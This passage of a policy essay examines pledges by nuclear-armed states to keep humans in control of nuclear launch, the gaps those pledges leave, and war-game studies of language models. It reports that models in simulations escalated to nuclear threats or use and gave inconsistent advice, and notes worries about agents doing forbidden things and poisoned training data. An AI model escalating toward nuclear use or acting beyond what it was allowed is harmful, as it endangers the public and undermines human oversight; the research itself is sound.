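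The idea, however, predates Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The commission's recommendation and McGuire's suggestion both came in 2021, and the commission had already given the wish to look responsible as a reason for a public promise. The war probably made a joint Western declaration more attractive, but no public evidence shows that any of the three governments would have kept silent without the war.

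### Why the commission refused a ban on autonomous weapons

The 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI accepted a restraint on nuclear launch and rejected a ban on autonomous weapons in the same chapter of their report. An explanation that applies equally to both proposals cannot explain why they accepted only one.

The commission was sympathetic to military autonomy from the start. Breaking Defense (2019) called its interim report "full-throated" in its defence of autonomous military systems and noted that it never used the phrase "human in the loop". The final report kept this position and explained the drawbacks of a ban. The commission pointed out that American weapons had used autonomous functions for more than eighty years, and feared that any clear definition of an autonomous weapon might restrict weapons the United States already had.

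The commission also expected autonomous weapons to save lives. It cited a study which found that misidentifying targets had caused about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan. Better recognition software might prevent some of these incidents. Robert Work, the vice chairman, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes in battle than people do (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). The commission warned that if a person had to approve every step of an attack, commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons.

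The commission claimed no comparable benefit for automated nuclear launch. Software that makes decisions about conventional targets faster or more accurate could be useful every day of a war. A president might never have to decide on a nuclear launch, and one mistake could be catastrophic.

The nuclear promise and the proposed ban on autonomous weapons also concerned different stages of an attack. The commission accepted autonomous weapons if a person authorised their use. Its nuclear promise was less of an exception to this position than it seems, because it required a human to authorise nuclear use but did not cover what happened afterwards. A ban on autonomous weapons would have prohibited automation in that later stage, where the commission wanted it.

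Legal force explains some of the difference, since a government can withdraw a declaration more easily than it can leave a treaty. But the commission did not propose even a non-binding promise to give up autonomous weapons, and its view of their benefits suggests that it would have rejected one. Verification does not explain the difference, because nobody could have verified either commitment.

| Explanation for the low resistance | Evidence | Does it explain why the commission rejected a weapons ban? |
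|---|---|---|
| The promise restated policy and cancelled nothing | Documented as policy; its effect on resistance is inferred | Yes, a ban would have taken away weapons the commission wanted |
| Few officials were paying attention | McGuire's recollection, partly supported by Vaddi | No, the commission examined both proposals |
| Leaders and commanders wanted to keep authority | Inferred; officers mostly spoke of mistakes | Only slightly, since the commission wanted humans to authorise both kinds of attack |
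| AI remained free elsewhere in NC3 | Documented in plans; McGuire describes unease about wider limits | Yes, a ban would have restricted what machines do after authorisation |
| The promise was neither binding nor verifiable | Documented; its effect on resistance is inferred | Partly, because a treaty would have been binding |
| It made three states look responsible beside Russia | Documented in how they presented it; the motive is inferred | No, the commission reported before the invasion, and a ban could also have looked responsible |

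The best explanations are that the promise required little and left other uses of AI open, because these account for both of the commission's positions. Inattention may also have helped the sentence get through the Defense Department, where officials had less time for the subject than the commissioners did.

People who disagreed with the commission about autonomous weapons also accepted the nuclear promise, so agreement on it did little to settle the larger dispute. A March 2021 commentary in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, set out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross and said that "almost everyone agrees" on excluding autonomous nuclear weapons. The committee wanted strict limits on other autonomous weapons, including on where forces may use them, and suggested excluding those that target people. It was asking what else governments should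 restrict. McGuire recalls spending considerable time on the same question at the commission and the White House, and finding no other clear line to draw.

### The resistance there was

Russia and China did not make the promise in 2022, though the evidence for this is partly indirect. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites a later news report in which an American official urged both countries to declare that only humans control nuclear weapons, which suggests they had not already done so. Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to get the statement that Xi Jinping made with President Biden in 2024.

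Silence does not necessarily mean opposition, especially in China's case. McGuire observed that Chinese officials are rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy, and the commission wrote in 2021 that China had resisted a formal dialogue on strategic security for nearly a decade. But at the review conference, China did fight a proposal it disliked, on material for nuclear weapons. It may have said nothing about human control because it saw no advantage in endorsing a Western initiative, or because it wanted to keep its options open.

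Russia had a more obvious reason to hesitate, since its Perimeter system would have invited questions about what human control meant. The ministers' statement recommending the three governments' working paper also condemned Russia's conduct, so Moscow was unlikely to support the statement. Both reasons are inferences, because Russia is not known to have explained its silence.

Disarmament advocates such as Burroughs complained instead that the conference's final draft contained vague commitments and "risk reduction" measures but no path to a world without nuclear weapons. Governments and campaigners had proposed several paths. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of countries mostly from the Global South, wanted negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons in phases and within a specified time. The New Agenda Coalition, which includes Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, asked for benchmarks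 to measure whether nuclear-weapon states were keeping their earlier promises. Abolition 2000, a network of campaign groups, wanted states to adopt a framework by 2030 and eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2045.

At the closing meeting, Malaysia blamed the lack of progress on the nuclear-weapon states' refusal to take "concrete, measurable and time-bound actions". The promise of human control had no deadline and required no measurable progress.

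Burroughs did not mention that promise, so applying his criticism to it is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the three governments had offered the promise as a risk-reduction measure. His criticism also does not imply that machines should have more control. Someone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons can welcome human control of launches while the weapons exist, and still object when governments present it as progress towards disarmament.

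Showing that such promises replace disarmament is harder, because it would require evidence that a government would have reduced its arsenal if it had had no easier measure to offer. Burroughs describes other obstacles to disarmament, unrelated to AI. China would not join arms control talks until the United States and Russia had made large cuts. The draft committed only those two countries to negotiate reductions, and Russia was at war in Ukraine.

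## What does human control of launch leave uncovered?

The promise of human control met little resistance partly because it still allowed AI to be used for other work in and around nuclear command. That work could still contribute to a launch. For example, if software wrongly reports an attack and a president believes it, he can start a nuclear war even though he makes the launch decision himself.

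Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that this kind of influence may be more dangerous than giving a machine authority over the weapons. He worried about AI that changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts on their behalf. The joint paper and the American review require human involvement in actions "critical" to "informing" a leader's decision, so how far the 2022 promises cover such influence depends mostly on what those two words mean.

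### How AI could contribute to a human order

A false warning is the simplest case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin considers November 1979, when a training tape made American screens show a Soviet attack. He thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who looked beyond the data could have realised that the warning was false.

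Lin is probably too sure of this. The tape corrupted the data that a NORAD computer sent to the other command centres, but the radars had detected nothing. An AI could have noticed the disagreement only if it took its data straight from the radar sites rather than from the NORAD computer.

The joint and American texts cover false warnings, since judging whether an attack is real must be critical to informing a president. A person therefore has to take part, but neither text specifies how much, so an officer who has ten seconds to endorse a program's assessment would count. Lin argues that even a chain with no people in it, from the satellites to a high-confidence recommendation, would still count as having a human in the loop as long as the leader decided. That is true of the British promise of "political control", but harder to reconcile with the word "informing" in the other two texts.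 Lin is right, though, that it remains unclear whether "the loop" includes early warning and advice on targets.

AI could also filter the information that reaches a leader without anyone thinking of it as part of nuclear command. Shanahan gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software picks out objects in images. Suppose such a program mislabels some vehicles near a border, an analyst's language model includes them in a summary, and a planner uses the summary to judge whether the enemy is preparing for war. By the time the president hears that judgement, nobody may remember where it came from. The 2022 wording would cover the labelling only if someone had classed it as critical, which nobody would have had a reason to do.

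Leaders also get information outside official channels. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. A government's promise about how it runs its own command system can do little to prevent this.

Ranking the options influences the president more directly. A president with only a few minutes to decide will probably pay most attention to the first one. Choosing which options to list seems critical to informing him, so the joint and American texts require a person to be involved. But a staff officer who approves the list may not know which options the software left out.

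AI can also shorten the time for a decision. Armed forces that plan and strike faster give their opponents less time to work out what is happening, and staff who receive an assessment in seconds may feel they should respond just as quickly. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The promises of human control set no minimum time for deliberation, though the joint paper has a separate measure on giving leaders enough time.

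AI in conventional war could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. Lin imagines an AI authorized to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces use the same satellites, its leaders may think a nuclear strike is coming, even though neither side has put AI into its nuclear command. AI Frontiers reports that in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before drones found them. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed state whose mobile launchers came under the same pressure might fire its nuclear missiles while it still could.

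The 2022 promises do not cover this case, because they concern a state's control over its own nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, adds that the United States applies a looser standard of "human judgement", rather than "human control", to conventional weapons. She thinks this difference could complicate the rules for platforms that carry both nuclear and conventional weapons.

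### Would people catch the machine's mistakes?

Most of these dangers would matter less if people reliably noticed when the software was wrong. Lin and Shanahan both doubt that people would, because of automation bias. Neither offers a measurement of this bias, and Lin cites only a consultancy's web page and a Forbes column for it.

Better evidence comes from the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and from the flight simulator experiments in which people overlooked problems that an automated aid had missed. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Paul Scharre added the example of self-driving cars. Some drove well for so long that their drivers came to trust them, then hit barriers, parked cars or a pedestrian without warning. Scharre thought it unrealistic to expect someone travelling at 70 miles an hour to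 notice a fault and take over in a split second.

All of these people were operating a machine directly and had seconds to act. A warning officer has minutes and can telephone a radar site, so he may do better. But no officer has ever seen his system handle a nuclear attack, whereas a driver knows what an ordinary journey looks like. These cases make automation bias in nuclear command likely, but they don't show how often a warning team would accept a wrong assessment.

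AI Frontiers argues, by contrast, that politicians are confident in their own judgement and would not follow a machine's advice against it. It also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". But people's stated trust is a poor guide to their behaviour, as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment showed.

The argument about confident politicians is also mistaken about whose bias matters. A president in a crisis would hear a general's briefing and would probably never see the program's output. If the general's staff had trusted the software too much, the president could act on its mistake despite being sceptical of AI.

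Scharre also raised the possibility that decision-makers would trust an algorithm too little. If they do not know whether to believe its prediction, they have one more uncertainty to deal with in an already confused situation. They might ignore a correct warning, or lose the extra minutes it gave them by arguing about whether to believe it.

### What language models do in nuclear war games

Researchers have also tested the advice, using language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models run invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and that some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts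 in a US-China crisis game and found that the models could be more aggressive. Their game had no nuclear options, but the two newer studies of nuclear decisions lack such a human comparison.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew.

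Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated GPT-5.2's action beyond what it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

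The 95 per cent figure, which made headlines, may overstate how often the models used a nuclear weapon. Payne scored each action for severity and seems to have counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. That includes a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final warning (950), so a game in which a model went straight to a threat without using a nuclear weapon would count. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. In some, players were told that their opportunity might not come again, and in others defeat became final at a fixed turn.

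Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a much simpler test on more models. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each model to recommend what a state should do. In the escalation scenarios, the model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

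| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Task | Lead a state over many turns against an opponent | Recommend one action from a list, once |
| Size | 21 games, 329 turns | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics |
| Nuclear threats | Nuclear signalling by at least one side in every game | 8 to 22 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model |
| Nuclear use | 95 per cent of games, by Payne's count | Under 2 per cent of escalation answers |

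The two results differ partly because Payne counted games with nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, it would do so at least once in about 47 per cent of 31-choice games (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the difference probably comes from the deadlines, the opponents and the way Payne counted.

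The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, which is the most useful finding for anyone considering them as advisers. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different nuclear strategies.

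None of this shows what would happen in a real command system. Payne's models had no staff, no sensors and no human above them. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, and the options left out steps a careful adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. AI Frontiers objects that studies like Payne's assume a leader who either consults an AI about a nuclear strike or has already handed it the decision, both of which it considers politically very unlikely. That is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as a forecast, but it applies less to Jensen and colleagues, who are concerned with software that helps staff prepare assessments and options.

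### The case for AI in nuclear command

Sarah Mineiro, who had worked at the Pentagon, shared Chris McGuire's view that it is wrong to bar AI from NC3 altogether. In the CSIS debate, she argued that AI was suitable for almost the entire system except the automated release of weapons, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the sake of debate.

Her main argument was that the president would have more time to think during a missile's flight if software sorted the sensor data and worked out the missile's path faster. She also wanted AI used for modelling, planning and exercises, which take place long before a crisis. She did not want generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to help write the response to an attack.

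Some Chinese experts have made similar arguments. According to a 2018 Tsinghua University report cited by Saalman, better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries do not trust each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely.

Scharre replied that there are no real attacks to train on, and that an enemy could tamper with the training data in ways that tests would not reveal. Mineiro conceded that training data was limited and, when asked, that it would not always be possible to trace who was responsible for a mistake AI had contributed to.

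By the end, Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less than the motion suggested. Scharre accepted automatic take-off and landing, and software that identifies a mobile missile launcher in an image, but he rejected a system that would predict a surprise attack. Mineiro wanted AI mainly to find patterns in large amounts of data and agreed that judgement should stay with people.

Scharre's example of the missile launcher shows a limit to judging AI by its reliability. Software may recognise launchers very well, and engineers can test whether it does. But Shanahan and Lin share Geist and Lohn's fear of AI that can find a rival's nuclear forces, and that danger grows as the software gets better.

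Cyber defence is easier to justify. War on the Rocks mentions it as an area where AI is making progress within NC3. Unlike nuclear attacks, attempts to break into networks happen constantly, so a program has real cases to learn from. The main danger is that a program could mistake an unusual but genuine message for an intrusion and block it, which would weaken the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

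Lin suggests that AI could even strengthen human control. The Defense Department continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble, drug use or criminal conduct. Software could search the large amounts of information this involves and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm identities at the entrance to a nuclear site, for instance by recognising how people walk.

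### Sorting lower-risk from higher-risk uses

Lin proposes six tests for uses of AI that fall between the absurd, such as letting AI decide to launch, and those that nobody minds, such as autocomplete in a word processor.

| Test | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would a mistake be? | Predicting when a part needs replacing | Recommending a critical course of action |
| Is there a similar civilian product? | Yes, with a record of how well it works | No |
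| Do people have time to review the output? | Choosing targets during peacetime planning | Choosing targets in real time |
| Can anyone check the output against the facts? | Tasks with a measurable best answer | Judging what an enemy intends |
| Can the system work without the AI? | Yes | No |
| Can something independent limit the damage if it fails? | Yes | No |

Lin does not weight the tests, because they measure different things. He advises policymakers to consider them together, and thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it passes. Simply counting passes could mislead, though. Software that detects missile launches might pass four tests, because it resembles civilian image recognition, engineers can check it against real rocket launches, officers can work without it, and radar offers an independent check. It would fail the two that matter most in a nuclear crisis, which are how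 much harm a mistake could do and how much time there is for review.

Lin also argues that the same software can be more dangerous in one arsenal than in another. A state with missiles in vulnerable silos may want to launch them on warning, so a false alarm could start a war. Getting rid of those missiles would reduce the danger without any change to the software, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

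Shanahan's concern is harder to address with tests like these, because they examine one use at a time. He thinks several AI systems, each acceptable on its own, could pass errors to one another and produce results nobody expected. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional systems exchange data with them or could. He writes that no current simulation can represent all of these systems together in a real crisis, so exercises and war games are necessary but insufficient.

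He considers language models a more immediate risk than people assume, because government agencies are already trying them out for other purposes. He thinks the models are still too unreliable for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and the inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues recorded support him. He is also wary of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across networks with little supervision, because it is much easier to tell an agent what to do than to make sure it never does something forbidden.

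In his 2025 article, Shanahan explains how such failures could happen but gives no case in which AI has distorted a nuclear assessment. He also accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of older computers. His argument best supports finding out where AI already influences nuclear decisions, since a government cannot manage an influence it does not know about.

### What is already in use

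Lin writes that no one has made public how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. In a study that SIPRI published in February 2026, Saalman draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports in a systematic attempt to work out how China, India and the United States use it.

In the United States, she found signs of AI in maintenance, diagnostics, testing and the management of the nuclear stockpile, and the national laboratories use OpenAI's models. In China, she links AI to missile guidance, bombers, radars and early-warning platforms. India's official publications mostly discuss conventional uses, though manufacturers appear to use AI to produce nuclear-capable missiles. Many of her examples concern weapons and support work, so they are of little help in judging whether AI shapes what a leader is told. The Chinese radars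 and early-warning platforms are the most relevant to that question, but China reveals little about its nuclear command.

People with inside knowledge contradict each other about the use of AI in NC3. Mineiro said in January 2025 that the United States already used AI in almost all of its NC3, including missile warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* partly supports her, describing simpler forms of AI in use in early-warning sensors. But Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems.

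The disagreement is probably about definitions. Mineiro used a legal definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations to meet goals people have set, and a lot of older software would fit it. Shanahan may have meant newer and more capable systems. Even so, his statement is hard to accept as it stands, because his own article quotes General Cotton's plan to speed up decisions with AI.

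AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that China's armed forces had published. None of the requests involved nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of restraint, but a government is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

### One leader with a few minutes

Even if every American officer takes the promise seriously, checks the software's work and tells the president where AI contributed, the president alone still makes the decision and may have about seven minutes to do it. In China, likewise, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch, according to AI Frontiers.

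A promise that a human will decide does not ensure that the decision will be careful. According to AI Frontiers, people under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and discarded them after longer discussion. A president with seven minutes to decide would have to choose from the first ideas proposed.

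Lin defends human control partly because wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in nuclear decisions. He adds that people who do not genuinely fear nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make such decisions. This is a good reason to prefer a human to a machine, but it depends on who holds office, and the 2022 promises do not address that.

This problem is much older than AI, so the promises can't fairly be blamed for leaving it unsolved. The joint and American texts help a little, because they require people to carry out the order and so preserve a chance that someone will object. A direct electronic link from the president to the missiles would remove that chance. The chance is small once an order reaches the missile crews, who check only that it is authentic.

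Sole authority also makes the other gaps more serious. If a mistaken assessment gets past the staff, only one more person, the president, has to believe it. A president who ordered a nuclear strike in anger, without an attack or any advice from software, would still be keeping the promise of human control.

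## Did the 2022 declarations establish a norm?

By October 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. These statements are the beginning of a norm against letting a machine decide. The wider promise of 2022, which also covered the information a leader receives and the steps that carry out the order, has spread much less. Nobody knows whether any state would keep either promise if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

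A norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct that states invoke, follow and hold against violators. Similar statements from several governments don't prove that one exists, since each government may have its own reasons and may change its mind. Five kinds of evidence would help:

- The states that made the promise repeat it under new governments.
- Other states adopt it, including rivals of the first three.
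- The wording stays stable enough that everyone is promising the same thing.
- States keep the promise when breaking it would help them.
- States criticise those who break it.

The fourth is the only one without evidence, and it should count most because a government loses little by repeating a statement.

### The same states under new governments

After Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, Lord West asked in Parliament what work the UK government was doing on AI in nuclear command systems. The UK Defence Journal reports that Lord Coaker, a defence minister, repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word, promising "human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI. He added that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and declined to discuss nuclear command in detail.

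The United States is a harder test, because the Trump administration reversed other American positions on military AI. The country supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor a year later, objecting to a "global governance regime" for the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Yet in autumn 2025 the administration joined Britain and France in restating their 2022 promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it again promised that "in all cases" a human would be "in the loop".

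In February 2026 Saalman thought American policy might be shifting, because the administration was putting competitiveness ahead of regulation and had not published its own nuclear posture review. The report to the conference about three months later removed some of that doubt.

France has had the same president since 2017, so its record is weaker evidence of whether the 2022 commitment would outlast a change of leadership. According to the Arms Control Association, France's 2026 report simply referred back to that commitment.

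### Which other states made the promise?

The 2022 wording gained wider support at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. The summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, copied the clause on human control from the 2022 joint paper and called such control "especially crucial". According to Saalman, 63 countries endorsed the document.

Most of the 63 endorsing states have no nuclear weapons, so they were not restricting themselves. Their endorsement still matters somewhat, because a norm depends partly on what other states expect of nuclear-armed states. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, which do have nuclear weapons, were among the endorsers, but China and India were not.

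Pakistan went further in a submission to the United Nations. It noted that some states had publicly committed to keeping meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, supported this principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Horowitz and colleagues had argued in 2019 that states unsure of their arsenals' survival have the most reason to automate, so Pakistan might have been expected to stay quiet. But nobody can check the promise, so it may be compatible with almost any plans Pakistan has.

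The United States tried hardest to persuade China. In a briefing on 2 May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

This statement is narrower than the 2022 texts. China made no commitment about how people and software prepare the leader's decision or carry it out. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the statement was much simpler than the American one and that he wouldn't call it an agreement. He still counted it as a success, because the two countries' accounts of an arms control meeting rarely contain the same sentence.

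India was slower to commit. Saalman described its AI officials as reluctant to discuss nuclear applications, let alone make commitments. Yet the month her study appeared, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told a UN committee that India supports the "principle" that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari's statement is better evidence of a norm than Misri's, because it gives a rule that could apply to any country, whereas Misri described what India would do.

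Russia said in its report to the 2026 review conference that it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The Arms Control Association quotes this wording from an unofficial machine translation. The language on human involvement is loose enough to fit Perimeter, if officers at a command post must still give the order. The oversight requirement fits less well, because Perimeter exists for the case in which those leaders are dead. Moscow could answer that the leaders exercise their oversight beforehand, when they give the post permission to act.

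Russia's choice of words is also odd because it had earlier objected to similar terms. In a comment to the United Nations on military AI, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them clearly. It then used "involvement" and "judgment" in a document of its own, where no other government has a say in what they mean.

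The Arms Control Association's survey has no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel doesn't officially acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it would decide to use them. North Korea is more worrying because a law it adopted in September 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. This is close to the opposite of a promise that a human will decide at the time, though the law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would start the strike, and it may mean only that subordinates have standing orders.

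### Are they all promising the same thing?

The wording has been less stable than the number of statements suggests. An early sign was the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that the United States invited other states to endorse. The February 2023 version included the 2022 clause on nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version omitted it.

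The reason for the change is unclear. One plausible explanation is that Washington wanted as many endorsements as possible for a document mostly about conventional forces, and the clause concerned only a few states. If Washington hoped to attract more nuclear-armed states, it failed with at least two, since Saalman notes that China and India shunned the declaration anyway. The United States endorsed the same clause in Seoul less than a year later, so it had not abandoned the promise itself.

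| Statement | What humans are to control | Does it cover the decision to use nuclear weapons? | Does it cover informing and executing that decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, July 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | By implication | Yes |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | The same | By implication | Yes |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No |
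| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Decisions on employment | Yes | No, but Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint |
| China, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons", where human judgement is "decisive" | By implication | Unclear |
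| United States, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | By implication | Yes, in looser terms |

Nearly all of these statements share only one element, which is that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The existing norm includes little more than that. Only the Western states and those that endorsed the Blueprint also address warning, advice and the transmission of orders.

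Even the American text changed slightly. In 2022 the Defense Department promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "for informing and executing" them. Dropping "critical" means a government can no longer exempt a step by calling it unimportant. But the new wording also omits "all actions", so a single officer somewhere in the warning process might be enough. Whoever shortened the sentence may not have intended either change.

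China's wording has changed more. In 2021, before any of the Western declarations, China advocated at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems". In 2024 it named nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it returned to the earlier wording, writing that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change.

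The white paper does not retract China's 2024 statement. Its rule presumably covers nuclear weapons, and a rule for all weapons would be broader than a rule for some. But if China had wanted to strengthen that statement, it would probably have repeated it in a document devoted to arms control. China's only explicit commitment on AI and nuclear weapons is still the sentence it agreed to with Biden.

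The meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026 did not change that. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting this to weapons. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a next exchange by November 2026, and a channel for communicating about incidents. War on the Rocks likens the Chinese sentence to the 2024 statement, but the resemblance is weak because a principle that covers all of AI does not commit China to anything specific about nuclear launch. The dialogue may matter more than the sentence if the two governments use it to discuss what each means by human control.

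The NPT review conference might have produced a common text, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022. The American, Russian and French reports therefore remained separate national statements, each worded differently.

### Why did the states that made the promise vote against it?

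The General Assembly first took up the subject in 2025. Six countries without nuclear weapons proposed the draft, which is dated 16 October. Mexico led the effort, joined by Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that human control and oversight "is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to explain how they implement such policies and to inform other states about this voluntarily, without prejudice to their national security.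 The preamble quotes the Biden–Xi statement and the 2022 wording, but credits the 2022 wording only to France and the United Kingdom.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Russia, North Korea, Israel, and the three states that had first made the promise, the United States, Britain and France. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other opponents as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

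In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they rejected the resolution because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they reiterated their commitment to human control and involvement, in the wording they had used in 2022. They evidently saw no contradiction between rejecting the resolution and keeping that commitment.

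The complaint has some basis. The resolution describes at length how AI could mislead leaders or shorten their time to respond, and the only benefits it mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. It does not address whether AI could improve early warning. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland also thought the text could have explained better how AI might help prevent nuclear war, and Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

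But Switzerland voted for the resolution and Japan abstained, so the missing benefits do not fully explain the votes against it. The three governments could have criticised the preamble and abstained, as China did. They probably objected more to something else in the text, or to the idea of such a resolution.

The 2022 promise and the resolution differ in scope. The promise applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions count. The resolution requires control and oversight of the command systems as a whole. Strictly speaking, a government could meet that requirement by supervising software that works on its own, but it would be hard to argue that any part of the system is exempt.

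Another is the resolution's request that states explain how they put human control into practice. Lord Coaker's refusal to discuss nuclear command shows how little the British government wants to disclose. The request is voluntary and has an exception for national security, so it would not have forced any state to reveal anything, but it would have given other states a standing reason to ask.

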